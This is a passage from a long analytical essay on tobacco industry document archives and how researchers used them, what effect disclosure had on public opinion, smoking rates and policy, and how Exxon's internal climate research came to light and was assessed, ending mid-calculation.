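The 416 documents pointed to a commercial motive. BAT wrote in a 1981 briefing, "We have no wish to aid or hasten any decline in cigarette smoking." BAT's scientists had thought since 1971 that smokeless tobacco was "probably" less hazardous than smoking, but four BAT papers from the 1980s on the case for selling it did not mention a health benefit. Those were marketing papers, which would naturally focus on sales, so the omission is weaker evidence than the 1981 statement.

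Most of the documents in the archive were written before cigarette companies started buying snus makers in 2002, so Peeters and Gilmore could not learn the companies' reasons from them. They turned to outside sources, including newspapers, trade journals, and 89 presentations that BAT and Philip Morris International had given to investors. Only six of the presentations referred directly to the companies' snus business. Peeters and Gilmore concluded that the companies had bought the snus makers defensively, to stop snus from competing with cigarettes and to claim that they shared the goals of public health. The scarcity of references to snus is consistent with this, but perhaps the business was just too small to interest shareholders.

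Records that the tobacco companies did not write provide a stronger check. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* (Tan, Kyriss and Glantz, 2013) examines how the industry tried to shape a 2001 report on supposedly less harmful tobacco products, which the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, wrote for the FDA. Tan and colleagues reduced several thousand search results to about 1,000 documents and arranged them by date. They discarded documents whose index records gave the wrong year, author or topic, and those whose meaning they could not determine.

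They then filed a public records request with the institute's parent organization and received 80 files containing all known written exchanges between the companies and the institute. The files confirmed their timeline. They still said the evidence could not show whether the lobbying had changed the report, since the institute might have reached the same conclusions on its own.

Novotny (2006), in *The "Ultimate Prize" for Big Tobacco*, describes a study by Kelley Lee and Jeff Collin that compared BAT's internal sales figures for China with official records of legal imports. The figures didn't match, which suggested large-scale smuggling. BAT's staff called this business "transit" trade, so searching the archive for "smuggling" would have missed much of it. *Smuggling as the "key to a combined market"*, a later study of BAT in Lebanon, also searched for "duty not paid" and "general trade".

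### What the archive cannot show

The archive holds only documents that survived, that a lawyer requested and that the companies failed to withhold. Nobody knows how much the companies destroyed. McDaniel, Intinarelli and Malone (2008), in *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, traced the international groups that cigarette makers set up to fight smoking restrictions, and they considered their findings conservative because the companies had a history of destroying documents. The archive also lacks most of the papers that the companies successfully claimed as privileged. These are probably among the most interesting, because they include lawyers' advice about smoking and health.

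Other files are missing because nobody sued the company that held them. *"Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda" in China* studied BAT's attempts to influence Chinese policy on secondhand smoke, but had few papers from BAT's Chinese subsidiary, which was not a defendant in the American cases. Peeters and Gilmore had the same problem with Imperial Tobacco, Japan Tobacco International and the Swedish snus maker Swedish Match. They found few signs that the industry had fought the EU's snus ban before it passed in 1992. They thought it more likely that the companies hadn't fought the ban than that the evidence was in files no court had opened, partly because they had also searched the papers of UST, an American snuff maker that was selling in Europe at the time.

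Litigation also affects which subjects the archive covers well. Because Minnesota's lawyers were trying to prove fraud, the archive covers nicotine and young smokers much better than, say, factory work. UCSF has the rest of what the companies produced as well as the documents that lawyers showed to juries, so a researcher can look for papers that contradict the plaintiffs' story. The bias would be worse if it had only the documents juries saw.

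The documents are good evidence of what a particular person wrote but poor evidence of how common an opinion was. Counting the memos that expressed doubt about lung cancer, for example, would not show what share of employees had doubts.

### Other industries

The library also accepts files that never passed through a court. It takes donations from journalists, campaigners and partner libraries, and papers that people have obtained through public records requests, according to UCSF Library. Its fossil fuel collection dates from 2019 and came from ClimateFiles, the Climate Investigations Center's database (UCSF Industry Documents Library (2019)). U.S. Right to Know, which investigates food and agricultural chemical companies, has given more than 200,000 pages to the food and chemical collections. European journalists supplied 14,000 documents about PFAS, long-lasting synthetic chemicals used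 in many consumer products.

Lawsuits still supply most of the documents. UCSF and Johns Hopkins University run an opioid archive that holds more than 6 million documents from cases against drug makers and is about to become much larger. The bankruptcy settlement of Purdue Pharma, which makes the painkiller OxyContin, took effect in May 2026. It requires Purdue and its owners, the Sackler family, to release more than 30 million documents, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid Settlement Now in Effect*. That is more than the Industry Documents Library held at the end of 2025.

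Purdue's release may also cover more than the tobacco settlements did. In a 2021 announcement carried by Business Wire, Purdue said that its repository would include hundreds of thousands of privileged documents and that the tobacco industry's had none. The bankruptcy plan changed after 2021, so the final release might differ from what Purdue promised. A 14-member board is overseeing the release, according to Cole Schotz's *Members Of Purdue Public Record Disclosure Board Named*.

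States have also required public disclosure of documents in their settlements with the e-cigarette maker Juul Labs. North Carolina required a public depository and put its state university in charge of the $1 million project, and the university brought in UCSF (UNC-Chapel Hill). Six other states and the District of Columbia obtained a similar promise in 2023. By February 2026 the library held 4.9 million Juul documents (Glantz 2026, *UCSF makes 60,000 more Juul documents public*), about a quarter of the tobacco archive.

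Reporters used the Juul files almost at once. In 2024 the news site STAT showed that two New York University professors who defended vaping had not disclosed ties to Juul, and several journals then published clarifications (Glantz (2024), in *UCSF releases 350K more Juul documents bringing total to over 2.2 million*).

Juul's competitors can also read the files. In December 2025 the company asked a federal court in Arizona to stop two rivals, NJOY and Altria, from using documents from UCSF's database, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Juul, NJOY, and Altria Battle Over Public Document Case*. Juul said it had uploaded privileged papers by mistake. Law360's *Juul Reaches 'Agreement' With NJOY Over Disputed Docs In Vape Patent Case* (2026) reported in January that the two sides had reached an agreement. Disputes like this give companies another reason to resist publication clauses, or to spend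 longer checking files before releasing them.

A small lawsuit can also produce a public collection of documents. In August 2026 UCSF opened a firearms archive with 694 documents from Fleet Farm, a Midwestern chain of shops that Minnesota had sued for selling guns to people who were buying them for others. The documents show that an employee warned the company in 2021 about a customer who had bought six pistols in just over a week. Nobody replied, and Fleet Farm made 11 more sales to him. It later used the same purchases in staff training as a "pretty obvious" example of what to look for.

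### Why the archive has lasted

Tobacco companies released their documents because courts ordered them to, but BAT's conduct at Guildford shows that a company can obey such an order and still make its papers very hard to use. The documents became easy to use once UCSF held its own copies and let anyone search them for free. Those copies have outlasted the companies' legal duties.

UCSF is independent of the companies, but it isn't neutral about smoking. The foundation's gift also paid for a center that studies the tobacco industry, and Glantz worked at the university for 45 years. Open access partly makes up for this, because a tobacco company that thinks a UCSF researcher has quoted a memo out of context can point readers to the full page and the pages around it.

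Funding has been less secure. The next large sum after the foundation's gift came from the federal racketeering case. Medical Xpress' *UCSF to receive tobacco papers, funding to improve public access to the documents* (2011) reports that in December 2011 the Justice Department filed a proposed consent order under which three tobacco companies would pay $6.25 million to improve free online access. Other collections have relied on grants, and the UCSF Industry Documents Library asks readers for donations because its usual funding does not cover many of its server costs. If a settlement orders publication but does not fund an archive, the money has to come from elsewhere.

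In August 2021, the month before the tobacco companies' duty to publish ended, UCSF's staff compared the records on the websites of Philip Morris, Reynolds, Lorillard, Brown & Williamson and American Tobacco with their own, and added documents that were missing or had changed. A few recordings and other media items were still in Minnesota a year later, according to UCSF Industry Documents Library's *New Tobacco, Food and Opioid Industry Materials Posted* (2022). The older papers are therefore safe, but UCSF can no longer rely on the cigarette makers for new ones and needs leaks, donations, or settlements that require publication, as Juul's did.

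## Whether the documents changed opinion and policy

Campaigners credit the tobacco documents with turning the public against the industry, reducing smoking and producing stricter laws, but the evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others. It includes polls on Americans' opinions of cigarette companies, surveys and sales figures on how much they smoked, and a few laws and treaties that refer directly to the industry's conduct.

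By the time the first papers leaked in 1994, almost all Americans already knew that smoking was dangerous. *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking* (Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018) collects polls going back to the 1940s. In 1954, 39% of Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. The figure was 94% in 1990 and 92% in 1999. Most smokers also knew about addiction before the seven executives denied it to Congress. Gallup found that 70% of smokers considered themselves addicted in 1991, and 72% did in 1999. The documents therefore can't have changed much by teaching people about cigarettes. They mainly revealed how the companies had behaved.

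### Distrust of the companies

Starting in 1997, the Harris polling firm asked Americans almost every year whether various industries did a good or a bad job of serving their consumers. That February, tobacco was the only industry with more bad marks than good, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Makers Get Poor Marks in Survey*. Its net score, the share saying "good" minus the share saying "bad", was −28. Tobacco scored −28 again in 1998, fell to −37 in 2001 and −46 in 2007, and recovered to −21 by 2011, its best result in the series (Digital Dealer, 2011).

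These figures are of limited use because the first dates from almost three years after the leak. If the news stories of 1994 ruined the industry's reputation, the Harris series began too late to record it. The steady score between 1997 and 1998 suggests that the later disclosures added little, though the 1998 poll may have come before much of the coverage of the Minnesota trial. The oil industry's score fell much further than tobacco's, from +24 to −31 between 1997 and 2011, even though no court had forced it to disclose documents on anything like the same scale.

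Some evidence suggests that cigarette makers were unpopular before the leaks. *Adult's perceptions about whether tobacco companies tell the truth* reports that in a 1993 survey Philip Morris commissioned in Australia, most of the public had an unfavorable opinion of the company, even less favorable than Americans' opinion of it. By October 1997, 64% of Americans felt negative about tobacco companies and 13% felt positive, according to a poll in Coleman (1998), part of *Tobacco Issues*, a compilation for Congress.

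Distrust was widespread a few years later. *Tobacco Companies' Public Relations Efforts*, a chapter of a National Cancer Institute monograph, cites a 2002 survey of 7,000 adults in California in which 83% agreed that the companies gave the public at least some dishonest information. In Australia, which had no equivalent of the American states' lawsuits, 80% of adults in a survey published in 1999 thought that the companies mostly or always failed to tell the truth about smoking and addiction. The American documents may still have influenced Australians, since their newspapers could report on them, but Australians evidently didn't need a trial of their own to conclude that the industry lied.

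The reputation of "tobacco companies" in general also suffered more than that of the particular companies whose memos had come out. In September 1999 Philip Morris commissioned a poll of 2,078 adults. Just over half had never heard of Brown & Williamson, whose papers had leaked first. 38% had a favorable opinion of R.J. Reynolds and 27% an unfavorable one, possibly because people associated it with Nabisco, a food business once part of the same group. In a separate study of 218 young adults, more than a third failed to connect Philip Morris with tobacco, and some confused it with the maker of Philips light bulbs.

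Opinion changed less on who was to blame for smokers' illnesses. In May 1997, according to Gallup's table, 64% of respondents blamed smokers completely or mostly and 25% blamed the companies. (Gallup's commentary dates this poll to 1994.) In September 1999, after the settlements, 55% blamed smokers and 30% blamed the companies. The margin of error was three points either way, so the fall in blame for smokers was probably real, but it did not last. In July 2008, 66% blamed smokers, which Morales, in *Most Americans Consider Smoking Very Harmful*, called close to a record.

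The companies' main defense in court was that smokers chose a risk nearly everyone knew about. People could accept this and still believe the companies had lied, and the public largely agreed with the defense even after reading about the memos. In July 1997 Americans opposed, by 54% to 41%, the main demand of the states' lawsuits, which was that the companies repay states for treating poor people with smoking-related diseases. Two years later, 51% sided with the Justice Department in its suit against the industry and 42% with the companies. The questions differ too much to measure a change in opinion, but neither result suggests overwhelming support for the plaintiffs.

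The companies behaved as if their reputations had suffered. In October 1997 Philip Morris told the Senate Judiciary Committee that smoking was addictive "under some definitions" and promised to stop debating the point outside litigation. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* attributes this to legal losses and "plummeting public opinion", though the fall in public opinion is harder to document than the legal losses. By 2000, the company's own research showed that it was one of the least trusted corporations in the country, according to *'Public enemy no. 1'*, a study of the industry's donations to AIDS groups. In 1999 it had started an advertising campaign about its charitable work, under the slogan "Working to make a difference".

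Investors were more forgiving than the public. The share price of Philip Morris's parent company had recovered all its litigation losses by 2004, according to *New century*, and that year a program called Building Public Trust gave BAT an award for communicating with its stakeholders.

### Whether people who distrusted the industry smoked less

Several surveys found that people who disliked the industry were less likely to smoke. The best known, led by Pamela Ling at UCSF, covered 1,528 Americans aged 18 to 25. Landman reported that young adults who supported action against the industry were a third as likely to smoke as those who did not, and that smokers who supported it were more than four times as likely to plan to quit. Ling credited anti-industry advertising for the hostile attitudes (UCSF, 2009).

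The survey questioned everyone only once, so it can't show which came first. One of the statements it used to measure support was "I would like to see cigarette companies go out of business." Daily smokers have an obvious reason to reject that, whatever they have read about the companies. An earlier study, *The effect of support for action against the tobacco industry on smoking* (Ling, Neilands and Glantz, 2007), used a survey of 9,455 young Californians and found that support for action was a separate attitude from mistrust of the companies. The distinction matters because documents showing that a company lied should first of all produce mistrust.

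In *Tobacco Denormalization and Industry Beliefs Among Smokers from Four Countries* (2006), Hammond, Fong and colleagues interviewed 9,058 adult smokers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia in late 2002, and interviewed about 75% of them again about eight months later. They measured hostility to the industry with three questions, including whether tobacco companies can be trusted to tell the truth. More than three quarters of the smokers said the companies could not be trusted to do so. Separate questions measured whether smokers felt that society disapproved of their smoking.

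At the first interview, the third of smokers most hostile to the industry had nearly twice the odds of intending to quit as the least hostile third. But hostility did not predict who had actually quit by the second interview. Social disapproval did, with the odds of quitting about 36% higher in the top third than in the bottom third. These follow-up results are the most informative because the study measured attitudes first. In this sample, 74% of smokers intended to quit, but only 9% of those reached again were not smoking.

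Smokers whose hostility had grown between the interviews also had about 35% higher odds of having quit. Hammond and colleagues count this as evidence for anti-industry campaigns. It could be, but quitting may well make people think worse of the industry. Two interviews can't show which change caused the other, since both happened over the same eight months.

### The "truth" campaign

The strongest evidence that exposing the industry reduces smoking comes from anti-smoking advertising. In 2000, the foundation created by the Master Settlement Agreement launched "truth", a national campaign aimed at teenagers. Its advertisements attacked the industry more than they warned about illness. In one, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside Philip Morris's headquarters in New York to represent a day's deaths from smoking. Such campaigns often quote the companies' own words.

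In 2005 Matthew Farrelly and colleagues evaluated the campaign using an annual federal survey of about 50,000 pupils in the eighth, tenth and twelfth grades. They compared smoking before and after the launch, and between media markets where teenagers had seen many of the advertisements and markets where they had seen few. Smoking had been falling by 3.2% a year before the launch and fell by 6.8% a year afterwards, according to CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department site that reviews such studies. The drop was larger in markets with more exposure.

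Between 1999 and 2002 the share of pupils who smoked fell from 25.3% to 18.0%, and Farrelly's team attributed about 22% of that drop, or about 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign. That is a large effect for advertising, but most of the decline had other causes.

The comparison between markets makes this much better evidence than the attitude surveys. Cigarette prices rose nationwide after the settlement, so the price rise alone could not easily explain why smoking fell faster where more of the advertisements ran. But the amount of advertising in each market wasn't assigned at random, and the markets may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as local smoking rules. A later study, *The influence of the national truth® campaign on smoking initiation* (Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues, 2009), followed young people over time to try to avoid the weaknesses of one-off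 surveys. It found that those with more exposure to the campaign were less likely to start smoking.

In 2012, Ruth Malone, Quinn Grundy and Lisa Bero reviewed 60 studies of efforts to expose the tobacco industry. Most suggested that these efforts reduced smoking, kept people from starting and made smokers more likely to intend to quit. Results for some other outcomes were mixed. The reviewers called the evidence "robust", but Bero was one of the researchers who had first analyzed the Brown & Williamson papers, so she was not a detached judge of their value. Much of the research on antismoking advertising also consists of one-off surveys like Ling's.

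These studies tested advertisements rather than the release of the documents, and a campaign can attack the industry without secret files. California began running anti-industry advertisements in 1990, four years before the leaks. One showed actors playing tobacco executives who discussed how to replace customers who had died. The documents gave later campaigns real quotations, which made the campaigns harder to dismiss as propaganda. They also helped to produce the settlement that paid for the "truth" campaign. The settlement may have been the larger contribution, since few governments elsewhere spent comparable sums on such campaigns.

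Hammond and colleagues note that many governments avoided attacking the industry because they lacked the political will or feared being sued.

### What the price rise explains

The main rival explanation for the fall in smoking after 1998 is price. When the states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, the average pack cost about $2.20 in shops, so that day's wholesale increase of 45 cents came to about 20% if retailers passed all of it on. Economists usually estimate that a 10% rise in price cuts cigarette sales by 3% to 5%. With the middle figure, an elasticity of −0.4, the predicted fall is:

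20% × 0.4 = 8%

The estimates range from a 6% to a 10% fall in cigarette consumption. Consumption had also been shrinking by about 1.5% a year in the 1990s, so the total expected fall is 7.5% to 11.5%.

The Agriculture Department estimated that Americans smoked about 465 billion cigarettes in 1998 and 435 billion in 1999, a fall of 6.5%. The Federal Trade Commission, which collects sales figures from the manufacturers, recorded a fall from about 459 billion to 411 billion, or 10.3%. The Commission's figure probably overstates the decline in smoking, because wholesalers who expected a price rise had a reason to stock up in 1998. Higher prices account for most of the fall on either measure, so the documents can have caused little of it. At most, about three percentage points remain unexplained, if the larger fall is paired with the weakest response to price. The companies also raised prices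 at other times in 1998 and 1999, and counting those increases would make the unexplained part smaller.

The price rise resulted from the lawsuits, and the companies might not have settled without the documents. In that sense the documents reduced smoking, but they did so by giving the states more bargaining power, and any 45-cent tax would have had the same effect on sales. The same calculation gives a fall of about 20% for the McCain bill's $1.10 a pack, though economists' estimates are less reliable for such a large increase. The failure of that bill may well have led to more deaths than the disclosures prevented in the same period.

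The long-term smoking figures are also hard to reconcile with a large effect from disclosure alone. In Gallup's polls, the share of adults who smoked fell from 43% in 1972 to 27% in 1989. It then stayed between 25% and 28% in every poll until the summer of 1998, through the leaks, the congressional hearings and the Minnesota trial. It was 23% in September 1999, but 28% in 2001 and 21% in 2008, and has since fallen to 11%, according to Gallup's *Tobacco Smoking*. Smoking therefore fell steeply before anybody outside the industry had seen the documents, stalled while the press was reporting on them, and began to fall again as cigarettes became more expensive and more places banned smoking. The documents may have slowly reduced smoking by changing social attitudes, but that effect would be very hard to separate from everything else that changed in those years.

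### What governments did with the files

The documents' effect on policy is easier to trace because officials had to give reasons for their decisions. The clearest early example is the FDA's attempt to regulate cigarettes. Under federal law, a product counts as a drug if its maker intends it "to affect the structure or any function of the body", so the agency had to show what the companies intended. David Kessler, the FDA's commissioner (no relation to Judge Gladys Kessler), announced in February 1994, before the leaks, that the agency might have grounds to act. The internal papers then gave him much better evidence. When the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, it relied partly on the companies' research and memos about nicotine. It also argued that the companies must have intended effects that everyone could foresee and that smokers wanted.

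In March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled five to four against the FDA. The majority held that Congress, by passing other tobacco laws, had shown that it did not want the FDA to regulate cigarettes. It did not say that the agency had misread the evidence. Although the documents could prove what a company had intended, they could not give the FDA authority that Congress had withheld.

During the legal fight, Philip Morris prepared for the possibility of losing. In a 1999 internal presentation that Tan and colleagues found in the archive, the company called reduced-harm products a "critical regulatory issue" and thought it "desirable to work with regulators" on the unanswered scientific questions.

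The World Health Organization (WHO) used the files more directly. In 1999 its director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, appointed a committee of experts, led by the Swiss health official Thomas Zeltner, to search the newly opened documents for attempts to interfere with the organization. The committee reported in 2000 that the companies had run a long and well-financed campaign against WHO's work on tobacco, in which they secretly paid consultants, used outside organizations that seemed independent, and tried to set other United Nations agencies against WHO. Nobody could have reconstructed most of this without the companies' files, because the campaign was designed to hide the industry's part in it.

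The findings shaped a treaty that WHO's member states were already negotiating. In 2001 those states, meeting as the World Health Assembly, urged governments to watch for links between the industry and members of their own delegations. The assembly adopted the treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, in 2003. Article 5.3 obliges governments to protect their health policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines that the treaty's parties adopted in 2008 advise officials to meet the industry only when strictly necessary, to do so openly, and to refuse partnerships with it.

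Article 5.3 is probably the best evidence that disclosure led to delegitimization in the strict sense. Most regulated industries have a recognized role in making the rules that govern them, but this clause treats the tobacco industry's participation as a threat. A government could reach that view from the health effects alone, but the WHO inquiry added a specific reason by finding that the companies had used their access to sabotage health policy. The treaty would probably have existed without the disclosures, since WHO's members had called for one in 1996. More than 180 parties have joined it. The United States, whose courts produced most of the evidence, signed it in 2004 but has never ratified it, so it is not bound by the clause.

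The treaty's guidelines also recommend publicizing the industry's conduct, according to Chen, Ho and colleagues (2019) in *Adolescent Support for Tobacco Control Policies and Associations with Tobacco Denormalization Beliefs*. They surveyed 13,964 secondary school pupils in Hong Kong. Among pupils who didn't smoke, those with a lower opinion of the industry were more likely to support all fourteen tobacco control policies in the survey, though the link was modest. For example, each extra point on a six-point scale of hostility to the industry was associated with about 12% more support for a smoking ban near building entrances. Among the 718 smokers, the link held for only two or three policies.

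Chen and colleagues also describe an American study that compared places with different amounts of anti-industry advertising. Places that had more of it showed greater support for bans on indoor smoking, but not for bans on tobacco advertising. This is puzzling if the advertisements worked by convincing people that the companies were manipulating them.

American opinion on smoking bans had mostly shifted before the documents came out. In 1987, 17% of Americans told Gallup they wanted a total ban on smoking in restaurants. By 1994 the figure was 38%, and in 1999, after five years of disclosures, it was 40%. Over the same years, support for banning smoking at work rose from 17% to 32% and then 34%. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Smith and McDaniel, 2016) argues that successful tobacco policies usually began in towns and cities and then spread to states and national governments. The local campaigns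 for smoke-free air had started long before 1994, and they argued mainly that other people's smoke was harmful.

Congress was slower to act. A month after the Liggett settlement of March 1997, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which opposed the industry, reported in *First Poll Since Liggett Settlement* that 73% supported congressional hearings on whether the companies had lied. That October, 64% of Americans said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate with close ties to tobacco companies. But in April 1998, only 22% said they would be less likely to vote for a member of Congress who opposed comprehensive tobacco legislation, and 63% said it would make little difference. Close ties to the industry could therefore lose a politician more votes than opposing tobacco legislation.

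Public support for the McCain bill was also weak. The same April poll, taken while the Minnesota jury was still looking at the industry's memos, described the bill's main terms and the arguments on both sides, and found 47% in favor and 46% against. Seventy percent thought its supporters mainly wanted the tax revenue, and only 20% thought they mainly wanted to reduce teenage smoking. Almost twice as many people called the bill too tough on the companies as called it too lenient. The documents didn't rebut the industry's tax argument, because proof that a company lied in 1969 does little to show whether a new tax is fair. In 2004 the Senate voted 78 to 15 to let the FDA regulate tobacco, but House negotiators dropped the measure.

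The FDA finally got authority to regulate tobacco in June 2009, when Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. The law's opening findings cite Judge Kessler's 2006 racketeering judgment, which relied heavily on the companies' files, as evidence that the manufacturers were still marketing to young people. The law also bars words such as "light" and "mild" on cigarettes unless the FDA allows them. Kessler's order had already barred such words for the companies in her case.

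Other forces mattered at least as much. Democrats had won control of Congress and the White House. Philip Morris supported the bill, and its smaller rivals complained that limits on advertising would protect the market leader, Marlboro, from competition. The law forbids the FDA to ban cigarettes outright or to reduce their nicotine to zero. The public was less enthusiastic than Congress, according to Gallup results in CSP Daily News' *Blowing Smoke*. Among people with postgraduate education, 62% approved of the law, compared with 36% of those with no more than a high school education, a group more likely to smoke.

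The law requires manufacturers to give the FDA the documents they have produced since June 2009 on the health, behavioral and physiological effects of their products. Getting such documents previously took a lawsuit or a leak. The agency can now read this research without having to prove fraud or survive a motion to dismiss, though companies can still ask it to keep trade secrets and other confidential material from the public.

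## Exxon's climate research, exposed without a court

In January 2015 David Sassoon, the publisher of the nonprofit news site InsideClimate News, asked his reporters to find out what oil companies had once known about climate change. One of them recalled in the site's *How We Got the Exxon Story* that the idea "landed with a thud" because nobody knew where to look. The reporters had no lawsuit, so they couldn't compel anyone to give them documents. By that October they and a second team of journalists had published enough of Exxon's old papers to put the company on the defensive, and several states began investigations.

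### From a hearing transcript to the memos

The first leads were public. A scientist who had helped run federal climate programs told one reporter that Exxon's scientists had worked with the government in the early 1980s. Another reporter searched the transcript of a 1980 congressional hearing for the names of oil companies and found one match, Henry Shaw of Exxon's research division. Shaw had attended a 1979 conference on the effects of climate change, and the organizers' archives in Washington showed that no other company had taken part. He had also coauthored a published paper about a supertanker that Exxon had fitted with instruments to measure carbon dioxide in the air and sea.

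Shaw was dead, but the reporters found his three coauthors. One of them, Ed Garvey, explained that Exxon had expected laws against fossil fuels and wanted lawmakers to take the company seriously when they debated them. Garvey led the reporters to other former employees, who suggested others. After eight months they had thousands of pages of internal documents, some from university archives. In its entry for the Online Journalism Awards, the site said it had obtained the company memos exclusively and published them with its sources' permission.

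Journalists at Columbia University and the Los Angeles Times were working on the same question. They read hundreds of documents in Exxon's historical collection at the University of Texas and in that of its Canadian affiliate, Imperial Oil, at a museum in Calgary.

In one of the earlier papers, from 1979, Exxon's staff wrote that, according to the most widely held theory, burning fossil fuels would cause "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". They also noted "great uncertainty" in the climate models. In a confidential briefing circulated to managers in 1982, staff estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1°C. They mentioned "potentially catastrophic events" such as the melting of the Antarctic ice sheet, but thought it premature to change the world's energy use.

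Later papers discuss what to tell the public. In August 1988, during a severe drought in North America, an Exxon public affairs manager drafted a memo on the "Exxon Position". He noted that scientists agreed on the role of fossil fuels in global warming, but advised the company to "Emphasize the uncertainty". The next year Duane LeVine, Exxon's manager of science and strategy development, told the board that scientists generally expected warming of 2.7 to 8.1°F by the middle of the 21st century, "with generally negative consequences". He warned that calls for immediate action could lead to "irreversible and costly Draconian steps". He proposed telling the public that regulators should wait for more science, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Exxon went from leader to skeptic on climate change research*.

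In 1990 a dissident shareholder asked Exxon to plan emissions cuts. The board replied that the facts and the projected effects were "very unclear". Yet engineers at Exxon and Imperial were already using climate projections to plan their work in the Arctic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What Exxon knew about the Earth's melting Arctic* (2015). In 1997 Exxon's chairman, Lee Raymond, told an oil conference in Beijing that global warming was not the "rock-solid certainty" many people took it for.

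LeVine's advice shows that Exxon chose what to emphasize with regulation in mind. It doesn't prove that Exxon lied, because in 1989 the high estimate of warming was three times the low one. The company's emphasis became harder to defend in the 1990s, as scientists grew more confident and its message stayed the same.

### ExxonMobil's reply

Exxon merged with Mobil, another American oil company, in 1999. Responding to the stories, ExxonMobil (2015) accused activists of having "deliberately cherry-picked statements" to suggest that its researchers had reached definite conclusions decades ago. It said that it had studied the climate openly for nearly forty years and that its scientists had published more than 50 peer-reviewed papers. It also put many of the internal documents on its website and invited people to read them all.

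Exxon's scientists published in journals and helped write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body on climate change. This is a good answer to the charge that Exxon hid its research. Reynolds, by contrast, told a scientist who was looking for carcinogens in smoke not to write a final report. If Exxon concealed anything, it did so by telling the public something different from what its scientists told other scientists.

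### Counting doubt in 187 documents

Two historians of science at Harvard measured that gap in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017). They sorted 187 documents by how easily the public could have seen them. These included the internal papers, the publications ExxonMobil had cited in its defense, and *New York Times* "advertorials", which are paid advertisements written like opinion pieces. They also recorded whether each document supported or cast doubt on the view that global warming was real and caused by people.

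| Type of document | Number | Took a position | Accepted human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 expressed doubt. In one from 1997, Mobil wrote that the role of "man-made greenhouse gases" in global warming was still unknown.

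To reach the 80% figure for internal documents, Supran and Oreskes disregarded doubts about whether the planet was warming in anything written up to 1990, and doubts about whether people were responsible in anything up to 1995, because the IPCC first reached those conclusions in those years. Without this allowance, only 3 of 18 internal documents plainly accepted human-caused warming, while 11 were mixed and 4 expressed doubt. The allowance is fair to scientists writing in 1982, but it makes Exxon's private view look more settled than it was.

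Nearly all the internal documents also predate the advertorials, so comparing them means comparing different decades. The peer-reviewed papers are a better comparison because many appeared in the same years as the advertorials. But the papers reached far fewer people. A typical paper had 21 citations, while Mobil and then ExxonMobil ran an advertorial every Thursday from 1972 to 2001 in a newspaper with millions of readers.

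Supran and Oreskes agreed with the company that it had not suppressed climate science, but concluded that it had misled the public by "contributing quietly" to the science while loudly promoting doubt about it.

### The criticism ExxonMobil paid for

ExxonMobil hired Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor at Cleveland State University who specializes in this kind of content analysis, to review the study. The company filed her paper in a Texas court in March 2018, while seeking to question the California officials behind climate suits against it. Neuendorf disclosed the payment in her paper, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change*.

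Neuendorf objected that people who classify documents should not know what the researchers hope to find. Supran and Oreskes had done the classifying themselves, and in 2015 Oreskes had tweeted that "of course" Exxon had deliberately misled the public, according to Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*. Neuendorf also complained that they had treated Exxon and Mobil as one company during the years when they were competitors, and that analyzing texts can't show how they affected readers.

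Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, answered Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president who had cited Neuendorf's review in the same journal. They pointed out that he had not disclosed that ExxonMobil paid for the review, and that no journal had peer-reviewed it. These are reasons to read the review carefully, but they don't answer her point about who did the classifying. Supran and Oreskes had agreed on 93% of their codings in a test sample, which shows consistency but would not reveal a bias they shared. They published the quotations behind each document's classification, so skeptics can check their judgments.

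The objection about Exxon and Mobil was more serious. The advertorials before 1999 were Mobil's and the internal papers were mostly Exxon's, so Mobil might not have known what Exxon's scientists knew. In a 2020 addendum, Supran and Oreskes separated the companies and widened their search to 1,448 advertisements. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 28 (72%) expressed doubt, compared with 81% in the original study.

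They also cited a 1983 report in which Mobil's staff wrote that doubling carbon dioxide might warm the planet by 3 to 6°F and that public concern could lead to "restrictions on fossil fuel and land use". The report shows that Mobil knew the theory, though its staff also stressed how uncertain it was.

The merged company can be judged on its own advertising, without attributing one firm's knowledge to another. In 2000 ExxonMobil ran an advertorial called "Unsettled Science" with a graph of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the North Atlantic. Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist who produced the data, called this use of it "very misleading", because one patch of ocean does not represent the planet.

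Neuendorf was right that none of this shows how many readers believed the advertisements. The study gives good evidence that the companies' public statements were misleading, but much less evidence that those statements changed anyone's mind.

### Checking Exxon's forecasts against the weather record

In 2023 *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, compared the temperature projections in the documents with the warming that followed. They found 16 projections in seven internal memos and five published papers, dated from 1977 to 2003. Exxon's scientists had modeled 12 of these projections, usually with academic partners, and had taken the rest from other researchers. Ten of the 16 matched the later warming, within the margins of error.

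A projection can fail because the model is wrong about the climate or because its authors guessed wrongly how much carbon dioxide people would emit. To separate the two, Supran and colleagues calculated how much warming each projection implied for a doubling of carbon dioxide:

warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in heating)

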